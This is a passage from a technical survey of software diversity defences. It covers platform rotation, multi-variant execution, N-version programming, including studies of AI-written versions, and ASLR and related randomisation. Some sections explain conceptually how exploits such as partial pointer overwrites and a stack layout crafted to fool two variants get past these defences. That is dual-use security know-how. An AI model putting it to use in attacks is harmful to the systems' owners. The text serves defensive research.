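They explained part of the pattern with simple arithmetic. If three of five platforms are weak, the service has a 3/5 chance of starting on a weak one. It always moves to a different platform, so from a weak one it goes to one of four others, two of which are weak. The chance of two weak platforms in a row is therefore 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%, and the chance of three in a row is 15%. A service that stayed on one randomly chosen platform would have a 60% chance of being on a weak one, however long the attacker needed.

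Even so, an attacker who can wait gets many chances to find the service on several weak platforms in a row. If the aim is to copy data gradually, rotation may not reduce the average loss, because the service still spends 60% of its time on weak platforms. Rotation also makes it almost certain that some data will be lost. Wiping each platform before reusing it would help, because the attacker would have to break in again each time.

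*Multiple OS rotational environment an implemented Moving Target Defense* (2014) reported a more favourable result. It tested rotation against commercial attack software, a network scanner and manual attacks, and found that rotation improved security, with fewer attacks succeeding when rotations were more frequent. The two findings are compatible if most of the attacks in this test needed more time than the service spent on one platform. A defender who doesn't know how long an attacker needs can't tell which result to expect.

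### Tests against AI attack agents

Few if any published studies seem to have tested AI attack agents against a moving-target defence. Most research on these agents concerns penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers from 2023 to 2026 and uses six categories, only one of which is defence-oriented research.

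Zheng and Zhu (2026) write in *ZERO-APT* that the usual test target is static and neither detects attacks nor responds to them. They added an AI defender that reads the target's activity logs and detects attacks as they happen. The attacking agent therefore faces a live opponent, but not a system that keeps changing. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) also describes a "critical gap" in knowledge of how agents perform against defences that change and respond.

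The timing condition suggests that AI agents would help attackers more against systems that change slowly. A finished exploit that reads a pointer and uses it is an ordinary program, so it runs equally fast whether a person or an AI wrote it. An agent that had to stop and reason between those two steps would probably take seconds, which is far too long against Shuffler or Morpheus. Defences that change network addresses or operating systems do so much more slowly. A person may take hours to get from a scan to an attack, and an agent that does it in minutes could beat a schedule that used to be fast enough.

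### Obstacles to deployment

*Rising From the Ashes* lists four reasons why moving-target defences and software diversity are not more widely deployed:

- Systems have to change faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds, and people can't reconfigure them that quickly.
- The work requires expertise in compilers, runtime systems or networks, which few people have.
- Every system has its own performance limits and dependencies, so a method designed for one rarely suits another.
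- There is no practical algorithm for deciding what to change, how often and at what cost.

The speed problem mostly affects networks and operating systems, since TASR, Shuffler and Morpheus all make their changes automatically. Compatibility problems are harder to avoid. TASR could not run a benchmark based on the Perl language, which generates code as it runs, and it needs some manual work to support programs with their own memory allocators. Shuffler breaks C++ error handling, as well as programs that load libraries while running.

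*Rising From the Ashes* suggests that AI agents could also schedule the changes, and they might well supply the missing speed and expertise. Choosing the schedule would still be hard, because the right interval depends on how quickly an attacker can use a leak and how long the attacker needs to stay in control, and defenders seldom know either.

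## What is gained by running several variants side by side?

Multi-variant execution protects a program without relying on a secret. The defender runs two or more variants of the program at once, gives them all the same input, and stops them if their behaviour diverges. An attacker who knows exactly how the variants differ still has to find one input that works on all of them. A random layout, by contrast, protects a program only while the layout stays secret, and re-randomisation only shortens how long it has to stay secret.

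*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) turned running variants side by side into a general method of defence. Knowlton had proposed running paired variants in 1968 as a way to find programming errors. Cox and colleagues chose differences between the variants that let them argue that a whole class of attacks must fail.

### One attack on two variants

A program has to make a system call to send data, open a file or start another program, so Cox and colleagues' monitor compares the variants at these calls. When one variant makes a call, the monitor pauses that variant until the other makes one too. If the calls match, the monitor carries out the call once and gives both variants the result, so the pair looks like a single program from outside.

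In the simplest pair, the variants' address ranges do not overlap. Every address in variant A starts with a 0 bit and every address in variant B with a 1 bit. The function from the earlier example might start at 00001000 in A and at 80001000 in B, which puts its last gadget at 0000100C in A and 8000100C in B. Suppose the program has a buffer overflow:

1. The attacker sends an input that replaces a return address with 0000100C, and the monitor gives it to both variants.
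2. Variant A jumps to 0000100C and runs the gadget.
3. Variant B also jumps to 0000100C, but it has no memory there, so it crashes.
4. The monitor stops both variants. A may have run some of the attacker's gadgets, but it has not completed a system call, so it has not sent or changed anything outside its own memory.

If the attacker sends 8000100C instead, B runs the gadget and A crashes. A's addresses all have 0 as their first bit and B's all have 1, so no address is valid in both variants.

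These layouts differ by only one bit. An attacker facing a single program with one secret bit would need at most two guesses, but both guesses fail against the pair. Reading the layout doesn't help either. The attacker can still crash the service, which Cox and colleagues accept in exchange for preventing a break-in.

### What the variants have to guarantee

The general argument rests on two properties. The first, normal equivalence, means that the variants stay in step on ordinary input. If the original program is in state S and variant v is in the matching state S_v, then for every ordinary input p

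C_v(T_v(S_v, p)) = T(S, p)

T is the step the original takes in response to the input, and T_v is the step the variant takes. C_v translates the variant's state back into the original's. If A keeps the original's addresses, C_v for B flips the first bit of every address.

The second property, detection, requires that any input that compromises one variant also put at least one other variant into a state the monitor recognises as an alarm, such as a crash. It isn't enough for the attack to have no effect on the other variant, because if B keeps running normally while the attacker controls A, the monitor may not detect the attack until their system calls differ. By then the attacker may have found a way to compromise B separately.

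Cox and colleagues could not fully prove normal equivalence for a real server. Their monitor checks it only at system calls, and they relied on informal arguments for behaviour between calls. A program that made a decision based on the first bit of an address would break the equivalence. An attacker might also break it by using some other flaw to push the variants out of step, then sending an input that only one of them was in a state to mishandle. The argument also depends on the monitor, the kernel and the tool that makes the variants having no exploitable flaws.

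### Which attacks each difference covers

Each difference between variants protects against a particular class of attack.

| Difference between variants | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Address ranges that do not overlap | Attacks that supply a complete address | Overwrites at a known distance, and changes to only the low bytes of an address |
| Instruction tags | Injected code | Code-reuse attacks |
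| Distances between pieces of code | Code reuse that changes only part of an address | Data-only attacks |
| Order and spacing of data | Overwrites that rely on the distance between two variables | Overwrites inside a structure whose fields keep their order |
| Masks on stored data | Data-only attacks that need a particular value | Attacks for which almost any value will do |

The partial overwrite from the earlier section shows the first gap. An attacker who changes the last byte of a pointer from 50 to 90 turns 00008450 into 00008490 in A and 80008450 into 80008490 in B. Both new addresses are valid and lead to the same code.

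Cox and colleagues' second variation tagged every instruction with a byte that differed between variants. Software checked and removed the tag just before the instruction ran. Injected code can carry the right tag for only one variant, so the tags can be public, unlike the key in instruction-set randomisation.

*Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to attacks that corrupt data. Cox and colleagues had already suggested varying the number that identifies the administrator. If that number is 0 in one variant and 7 in the other, an attacker who overwrites a user's number with 0 gets administrator's rights in only the first.

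Variants can also run on different types of processor. Cox and colleagues decided against this because they couldn't prove that no attack would work on both. They cited the winning entry in a 1984 programming contest, a string of bytes that ran on two unlike computers. *DMON* (2019) ran one variant on a 64-bit Intel-type processor and one on a 32-bit ARM processor. In security-critical server programs, only 1–3% of the gadgets usable without a complete address survived on both, which is strong protection but not a guarantee. This setup also requires the monitors to communicate over a network.

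*Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) arranges the code so that when an error shifts the execution position in every copy by the same amount, the copies are guaranteed to land on different instructions, provided the shift is above a minimum size. The method is meant to catch faults in small industrial controllers, and the paper contains little about what a deliberate attacker could do.

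Comparing outputs also blocks many information leaks. In *Divide and Conquer*, Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) added a flaw to the web server nginx and attacked it under ReMon, an established monitor for Linux. ReMon stopped the attack when nginx tried to send the first leaked code pointer, because the two variants' replies contained different pointers. A leaked password would have been the same in both replies, so ReMon would have let it through unless the variants also stored their data differently.

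Malicious scripts are harder to stop. In the attack by Snow and colleagues, a script in the browser read a pointer and calculated the other addresses from it. If two browser variants ran that script, each could calculate its own correct addresses without sending anything for the monitor to compare. *Sharing is Caring* (Vinck, Abrath and colleagues, 2022) describes Detile, a system that addresses this by comparing the values two browsers produce at each step of a script.

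None of these differences affects a logic error such as the missing check on invoices, because both variants show the same invoice, so the monitor detects no mismatch.

### The CFAR programme

DARPA later paid several teams to make the method practical through its Cyber Fault-tolerant Attack Recovery programme, which is now complete. *CFAR*, DARPA's page on the programme, describes the aim as using spare processor cores to improve security. The programme was meant to protect existing military software without retraining its users.

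A team led by the research company Galois used the multicompiler to make the variants. Its partner Trail of Bits worked on programs without source code. Trail of Bits' *Protecting Software Against Exploitation with DARPA’s CFAR* (2018) explains that machine code does not mark where one stack variable ends and the next begins. The company's tool had to find these boundaries before it could shuffle the variables. When it couldn't find them, for example in functions that take a varying number of arguments, it left the stack frame in one piece.

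Galois' *Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity* reports that a separate team attacked the diversified programs with access to the source code and every variant, and in later rounds to the full contents of each variant's memory. They still failed to exploit the overflows, use-after-free flaws and information leaks in the tests. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't need secrecy, although it comes from the team that built the defence and doesn't include the number of attempts.

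### How two safe variations can be unsafe together

Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* shows why the probability that an attack succeeds against all N variants can differ from P^N, where P is its probability of succeeding against one.

Suppose a function has a 32-byte buffer followed by a 16-byte variable and the return address. The attacker wants to call another function, which sits at 00002000 in variant A and at 80002000 in variant B. Both variants have the same stack layout, so the return address starts 48 bytes after the beginning of the buffer in each. The attacker can put only one value there, so the attack fails in one variant.

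Now suppose the defender also shuffles the stack variables, hoping to stop the attacker from overwriting the 16-byte variable. In B, that variable moves in front of the buffer, so the return address starts only 32 bytes after the beginning of the buffer. One input can now supply both addresses:

| Bytes of input | Contents | Effect in A | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | Filler | Fills the buffer | Fills the buffer |
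| 32–35 | 80002000 | Overwrites the variable | Replaces the return address |
| 36–47 | Filler | Overwrites the variable | Overwrites the caller's data |
| 48–51 | 00002000 | Replaces the return address | Overwrites the caller's data |

Both variants return to the function the attacker wanted, each at its own correct address. They then make the same system calls, so the monitor detects nothing wrong. Shuffling the stack has removed the protection that separate code addresses provided.

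A third variant can restore it. If variant C has A's stack layout but its own range of code addresses, bytes 48–51 would have to hold an address that is valid in both A and C, and no such address exists. Galois recommends including a pair of "twins" like A and C, with the same data layout but different code layouts and masks. Another variant with the data in reverse order can catch overflows that reach in only one direction. In 2006, Cox and colleagues gave the general rule that, for each class of attack, two of the variants should differ only in the variation that covers it. Combining n two-way variations this way takes n + 1 variants.

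*Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) presents several such combinations. One example on Galois' site involves SafeStack, a compiler feature that moves vulnerable buffers to a separate stack. An overflow normally has to cross a return address to reach the caller's data, and damaging that address reveals the attack. The separate stack has no return addresses, so the overflow can reach the caller's data unnoticed.

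Masks have a weakness even on their own. If an attacker writes V using variable X's mask and the program reads it using variable Y's mask, the program gets V XOR mask X XOR mask Y. With 64-bit masks, the chance of getting one particular value is 1 in 2^64. But a program that checks whether a user is an administrator may accept any nonzero value, and the attacker will almost certainly produce a nonzero value in every variant. Galois therefore made the monitor compare the values themselves whenever the program used them in a decision.

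### Harmless disagreements

A monitor that stops a healthy program is of little use, and variants can disagree for many harmless reasons. Cox and colleagues first ran theirs on separate machines, where a web page that included the time could cause a false alarm. They moved both variants to one machine and gave them the result of a single system call, but programs also receive input in other ways:

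- Clocks and random numbers: a program can read the processor's time counter or random number generator directly, so two variants get different values. A monitor has to intercept these reads and supply the same value to both.
- Signals: the operating system can interrupt a program at any moment to report an event, and the variants may be at different points when it does.
- Threads: parallel threads may run in a different order in each variant. *Multi-Variant Execution of Parallel Programs* (2016) notes that this often changes even the system calls that matter most for security. One remedy is to record the order in one variant and impose it on the rest.
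- Shared memory: a program can exchange data with another process through memory that both can use, without a system call.

Shared memory is also a security problem, because a compromised variant could use it to attack another process without the monitor detecting it. Most older monitors blocked access, but Vinck, Abrath and colleagues found that Apache, Firefox and Chrome always need it. Their monitor first intercepts every access to shared memory, then uses the results to add faster checks to the instructions that make those accesses.

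Some programs also behave differently when their addresses change. For example, a program may sort objects by address and print them in that order. *Diagnosing and Neutralizing Address-Sensitive Behavior in Multi-Variant Execution Systems* (Schelfhout, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 13 standard benchmark programs, each run as variants with data at different addresses. The variants of two programs disagreed without any attack. One of these disagreements appeared only at an extra check that the researchers had added, so it would usually have gone unnoticed.

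This is a serious obstacle because stopping data-only attacks requires different data layouts. Schelfhout and colleagues' monitor can detect when two outputs differ only because they contain pointers to the same object, and let the program continue. But if the variants have taken different paths through the code, the monitor can't distinguish a harmless difference from an attack, and someone has to find and change the code responsible. The researchers expect these changes to be small.

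A false alarm can reveal a real fault. In *Double Helix and RAVEN*, another CFAR project, Co, Davidson and colleagues (2016) saw variants disagree on ordinary inputs and assumed that their tool had broken the program, but found that the original program read and wrote past the end of a buffer without showing symptoms on those inputs.

### The cost of monitoring

Cox and colleagues ran two variants of Apache side by side on a server with one Pentium 4 processor. Under a light load, the average response time rose from 2.35 to 2.77 milliseconds. Under a full load, the server delivered 48% less data, because it had to do all its computation twice.

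On a machine with spare cores, the variants can run in parallel, and much of the remaining slowdown comes from checking system calls. Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues timed a trivial system call at 0.09 microseconds without a monitor, 17.03 when a separate process checked it, and 0.64 when ReMon checked it inside the program's own process. The separate process is harder for a compromised variant to tamper with, so ReMon uses it for the riskiest calls. For low-risk calls, ReMon lets the leading variant continue before the others catch up, which slightly delays detection.

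ReMon's developers measured a slowdown of 3% with two variants on a standard set of processor benchmarks, and 10–11% on parallel ones. Galois aimed for a slowdown of about 10% from the monitor and another 10% from the variations, and met these goals on Apache with most of its variations combined. Its check for use-after-free attacks on the heap was one of the few variations that caused a larger slowdown.

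These figures don't include the extra hardware. Two variants need about twice the processor time and memory of one. According to Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues, this is one reason the method has seen "little to no adoption". Recent systems therefore run several variants only for the riskiest parts of a program. Yeoh, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *sMVX* that their system slows two servers about as much as other leading systems do, but uses 20% fewer processor cycles and 49% less memory.

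FortDivide, built by Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues, runs a second variant only while a server interprets an incoming request, which takes about 7.5% of the processor time in nginx. With FortDivide, nginx kept 97% of its normal throughput, but the smaller server lighttpd kept only 71% because it switched modes too often for the amount of work it did.

Partial monitoring also creates new openings for attackers. In the fastest configuration, nginx sent its replies with only one variant running, so the pointer leak that ReMon had stopped got through. In another successful attack, the attacker corrupted a code pointer while both variants were running, and the program used it after the second variant had paused. The researchers could block this attack by keeping both variants running until the program had sent its output, which meant monitoring more of the program.

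## Can separately written programs avoid sharing the same flaws?

Every variant from a diversifying compiler keeps the original program's flaws, such as the missing check on invoices, and differs only in how an attacker can exploit them. If different people each write their own version of the program, some versions may not have a given flaw. Attackers may then have to repeat the work of finding a flaw (D) as well as the work of fitting an exploit to it (A).

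N-version programming tries to avoid shared flaws by having several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. Usually all the versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Suppose each version fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together on one input in a million, and at least two of three versions fail together on about three in a million.

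Engineers developed the method to guard against accidents, so most experiments count wrong answers on random inputs. These counts are only indirect evidence about security, because many wrong answers are useless to an attacker, who can instead search for the rare input that defeats several versions at once.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming was in use by the 1980s. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Both examples come from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which reports the best-known test of whether separate versions fail independently.

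Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write an anti-missile program in Pascal. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

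Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent one. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

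About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all of those 37. Such coincidences also occurred between programs written by students at different universities.

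However, the same mistake did not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

The experiment covered one task, and the programs were at most 1,004 lines long. Most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless.

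### Why some inputs defeat many programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible versions that fail on input x. If we choose two versions at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

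average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term on the right is what the probability would be if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, so the first term alone is correct only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A randomly chosen version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.001², or one in a million. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, which is 100 times as high.

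Voting still helps in this example. A majority of three versions fails on 28 inputs in 100,000, compared with 100 for a single version. That is an improvement of about 3.6 times, but if the versions failed independently, it would be more than 300 times.

An attacker who can find the hard inputs has even better odds. On a hard input, a single version fails with probability 10% and a majority of three versions fails with probability 2.8%, no matter how rarely such inputs occur in normal use.

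Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case in which single versions failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. Reducing the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty across inputs because nobody had measured it for real programs. They also showed that voting makes a wrong answer more likely on any input that more than half of versions get wrong. If 60% of versions get an input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions raises that figure.

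In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. How often two versions fail together then depends on whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the hard inputs mostly differ, the versions may fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. Choosing methods with different weaknesses is therefore better than simply keeping the teams apart.

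### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI agents instead of students. They made 69 attempts with combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
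|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, in a million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI programs had fewer joint failures in total, but their failures matched closely. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different programming languages helped little, since 81 of the 146 such pairs in different languages also failed on exactly the same inputs.

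Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

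Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three versions. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They see this as strong evidence that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. The average exaggerates the benefit, though, because one program accounts for more than half of the single-version failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting can overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake shared by two or more of the three versions.

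Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of the shared faults in their experiment, but Ron and colleagues traced many of theirs to parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous. One example is a rule for comparing angles that gives different results depending on which of two equivalent angles a program uses. If ambiguity is the cause, rewriting the specification may prevent more shared faults than adding another model.

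### Pairing AI programs with human ones

Almeida, Campos and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI-written programs with about 19,000 older ones that people had submitted to a programming contest site before AI models were in common use. The study used 14 models (five commercial ones from Google and OpenAI, and nine with openly available weights) and four languages: C, C++, Java and Pascal. There were three tasks:

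- *3n+1* asks for the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from a range of starting numbers.
- *Factovisors* asks whether one number divides the factorial of another.
- *Factors and Factorials* asks for the prime factors of a factorial.

A pair of programs counted as failing only if both failed on the same test. The gain from pairing is the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. If failures were independent, pairing programs that each fail once in 10,000 tests would give a gain of 10,000.

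| Task | Failure rate of single programs | Gain, two human programs | Gain, two AI programs | Gain, one of each | Gain if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3n+1* | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| *Factovisors* | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| *Factors and Factorials* | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | – | 100,000 |

In the first two tasks, the mixed pairs did best because programs by people and by models were prone to fail on different inputs. On each of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for *3n+1*, for example, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of those by commercial models. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this effect for methods with different weaknesses.

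The exact gains are less reliable than this pattern. To compare programs at such low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst ones until most of the rest were perfect, so each gain may depend on a few faulty programs. One combination of human programs and open models had a gain of more than 2.9 million, but the researchers warn that this figure is deceptive because the human program provided nearly all the reliability. The models may also have seen these old contest tasks in training.

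Counting a pair of programs as successful whenever at least one is right also assumes that the system can identify the correct output. A monitor that only compares the two outputs can't tell which one is correct.

### Rewriting a fault-tolerant system

*PatchyBFT* applies AI-written diversity to larger programs. A fault-tolerant system runs the same service on several machines, called replicas, which agree on each step. A system with four replicas can tolerate one that fails or behaves maliciously. But if all four run the same code, an attacker can use one flaw to take over all of them.

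The developers of PatchyBFT worked on three such systems written in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory corruption. They gave an AI model one function at a time, together with the definitions of the data it used, and asked for a different and safe implementation that could replace it directly. Each replacement then had to pass several checks:

1. The program had to compile and pass its existing tests.
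2. A tool for detecting copied code had to find the new function sufficiently different from the old one, and the compiled machine code also had to differ.
3. One replica with the new function had to work with three unmodified replicas, even after one replica was made to crash.
4. Four replicas with different sets of replacements had to work together through the crash of their leader.

Replacements written by open models passed the first three checks 6.5% of the time, compared with 19.4% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Each successful replacement cost less than 10 cents, and the developers could replace up to 65% of a system's code. After the fourth check, they discarded seven more replacements, four of which caused trouble only when combined with others. The final version of one system then ran for 24 hours and handled 3.3 billion requests without a failure.

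The developers also tested whether rewriting removed known bugs, without telling the models about them. Three disappeared: an unpublished bug that let a malicious replica impersonate another, and two published vulnerabilities in Rust code. A fourth bug, an error in the quorum (the number of replicas that have to agree), survived. A model detected the error, but fixing it would have meant changing the function's inputs, which the instructions didn't allow.

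The models were given the original code and general instructions to fix any bugs they found, which weakens this result as evidence for diversity. They may simply have repaired the three bugs, in which case installing the same repair on every replica would have worked equally well. The developers had tried giving the models only a description of what a function should do, but the resulting code did not fit the rest of the program.

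The researchers leave open whether different models can write code whose faults are fully independent. Their checks show that the replacement code looks different and works in the tests, but they don't show that it has different vulnerabilities. The researchers also don't know why making a model's output more random had little effect on the results, or how best to rewrite several connected functions at once, which some bugs would require.

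### A monoculture of AI authors

According to survey figures cited in *PatchyBFT*, 80% of professional developers use AI models, and 50% use them every day. If a few models write much of the world's software, programs from unrelated companies may begin to contain the same mistakes.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Programs by the same model resembled each other much more than programs by different models did. In C++, average similarity was 0.76 for the same model and 0.55 for different ones, on a scale where identical programs score 1. Asking for an unconventional solution made little difference.

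Failures also overlapped, and for about 66% of pairs the overlap was too large to be a plausible coincidence. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept. That is a bad sign for security, because attackers often look for flaws in edge cases.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Using several models is therefore better than asking one model several times, but the versions' errors are still far from independent.

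Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In this study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but each still tended to repeat its own mistakes. If everyone uses the same model, a better one may therefore reduce errors without making the resulting programs much more diverse.

Unlike identical copies of Windows, two programs in a monoculture of this kind may share a mistake but have different layouts and need different exploits. An attacker would still have to do the work measured by A for each program, but D would fall because the attacker would know what to look for. The attacker could also ask the same model to write a similar program and study its mistakes.

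The evidence so far concerns wrong answers to small problems, so it doesn't show how often exploitable flaws recur in software that companies use. The concern with AI models is that a few of them could replace a very large number of human programmers, each with their own habits. The evidence doesn't show that models share mistakes more than people do. Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes, and when Almeida and colleagues tested the *3n+1* task, the AI pairs did much better than the human pairs.

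### Buying different products

An organisation can also get separately written software by buying competing products. This is cheaper than commissioning several versions, because other customers have already paid for much of the work.

How much using different products helps depends on how often they share vulnerabilities. *PatchyBFT* cites Garcia and others, who studied this for operating systems and found that using different ones benefits systems designed to survive intrusions. It describes a suitably diverse set as sharing "almost no bugs". That probably depends on which operating systems are chosen, since related ones may share code, and different ones often run the same browser or database. Counts based on public vulnerability records can also miss shared flaws if nobody checked whether a flaw in one product was present in another.

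Schneier objects to mixed networks because an intruder can enter through a hole in any product. Invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one product at a given time, and that flaws in different products are independent. A company could run one product on all its machines or divide the machines equally among five products.

| | One product | Five products |
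|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker can enter somewhere | 10% | 41% |
| Average share of machines open to attack | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that most machines are open at once | 10% | 0.9% |
| Chance that all machines are open at once | 10% | 0.001% |

Using five products is better for a service that can keep running as long as most of its machines work, but worse if every machine holds the same secret documents, because the attacker then has to break into only one of them.

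The calculation also assumes that the company patches five products as well as it would patch one. If its staff fall behind and the chance of a usable flaw in each product doubles to 20%, the attacker can get in somewhere 67% of the time, and the average share of machines open to attack also doubles. The chance that most machines are open at once rises to about 6%, which is still below the 10% for one well-patched product.

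Someone also has to test and maintain each separate version written by AI. PatchyBFT suggests generating new replacements whenever the original function changes. This takes little effort, but every replacement has to go through the checks again.

People may not use independently written programs even when they already exist and a great deal of money is at stake. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum has several that can run its protocol, but according to *PatchyBFT*, operators rarely take advantage of them.

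## Where is randomisation in use, and what does it cost?

Almost everyone with a computer or phone has ASLR, because Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS and Android all turn it on by default. Ethereum's operators, by contrast, have to make an effort to run a less common program. In 2014 Larsen and colleagues described ASLR as the only probabilistic defence that anyone had deployed. A few systems have since gone further, but they either have few users or leave the extra randomisation off by default.

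### ASLR, KASLR and their gaps

ASLR spread because it adds so little overhead, and several of its weaknesses come from keeping that overhead low. On Linux, aligning large libraries for speed removes nine random bits from their addresses. Windows chooses each library's position once per boot so that programs can share one copy in memory. An attacker who learns that position from one program can use it against another until the machine restarts. Android starts most apps by copying a parent process that has already loaded the common libraries. This saves time and memory, but the apps all inherit the parent's layout, as Apache's child processes did.

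Linux, Windows and macOS also randomise the kernel's position at each boot (KASLR), while FreeBSD's kernel stays at a fixed address. The timing attacks on Linux show that KASLR does little against someone who can already run a program on the machine.

Linux shuffles the fields of sensitive kernel structures only if whoever builds the kernel selects that option. The option suits organisations that build their own kernels and keep the seed that determines the order private. A public distribution has to make the seed available, because drivers compiled later must use the same field order. Shuffling also interferes with forensic tools that examine kernel memory, because they rely on the usual order. A milder setting keeps fields that share a cache line together, which reduces the slowdown caused by shuffling but leaves fewer possible orders.

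### Relinking at every boot

OpenBSD, a free operating system focused on security, also randomises the order of code inside its kernel. Each machine keeps the kernel's compiled files. After every boot, a script links them in a new random order in the background, and the machine runs the new kernel the next time it starts. According to a project email quoted in *OpenBSD security features*, the linking takes less than a second on a fast machine.

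OpenBSD reorders the standard C library and several others as it starts up, which makes users wait longer. Since version 7.3, released in 2023, it has reordered them while the network starts. It also prints each library's name so that operators can see the boot has not stalled. The same release, according to OpenBSD's list of changes, extended support for execute-only code, which makes the shuffled code harder for an attacker to read.

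The method shuffles whole compiled files, so functions from the same source file stay together. All programs on the machine also share one layout of the C library until the next boot, so a leak in one program helps an attacker against the others. *Selfrando* (Conti, Crane and colleagues, 2016) gives both as reasons to shuffle every function separately each time a program starts.

In January 2023 Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder, suggested relinking the remote login server, sshd, at every boot as well. He also wanted to stop logged-in users from reading the sshd file, in case they used what they learned to attack the same machine remotely. *KARL (Kernel Address Randomized Link)*, part of isopenbsdsecu.re's critical review of OpenBSD's defences, calls this threat model "a bit convoluted". Nobody seems to have published a comparison, so it is hard to tell how many attacks relinking has stopped.

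In June 2020 Kristen Carlson Accardi proposed a finer method for Linux, shuffling the kernel's functions at each boot, which added about a second to the boot time. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, some parts of the kernel stayed in place, and hacking contests soon included challenges based on getting around the shuffling. The standard kernel does not seem to include it.

### The trial in Tor Browser

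The best-documented trial of fine-grained randomisation in a consumer program was in Tor Browser, a version of Firefox that hides its users' identity and location. In 2013 the FBI identified some of these users with an N-day attack, which exploited a publicly known Firefox flaw on the computers of people who had not installed the latest version. Conti and colleagues designed selfrando, the randomisation tool used in the trial, to make it harder to adapt Firefox exploits to Tor Browser.

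Selfrando adds a small tool to the ordinary build process. The tool records in the program file where each function begins and which instructions refer to it. When the browser starts, an added routine puts the functions in a random order, corrects the references and makes those records inaccessible. The developers did not have to change the browser's source code or use a special compiler.

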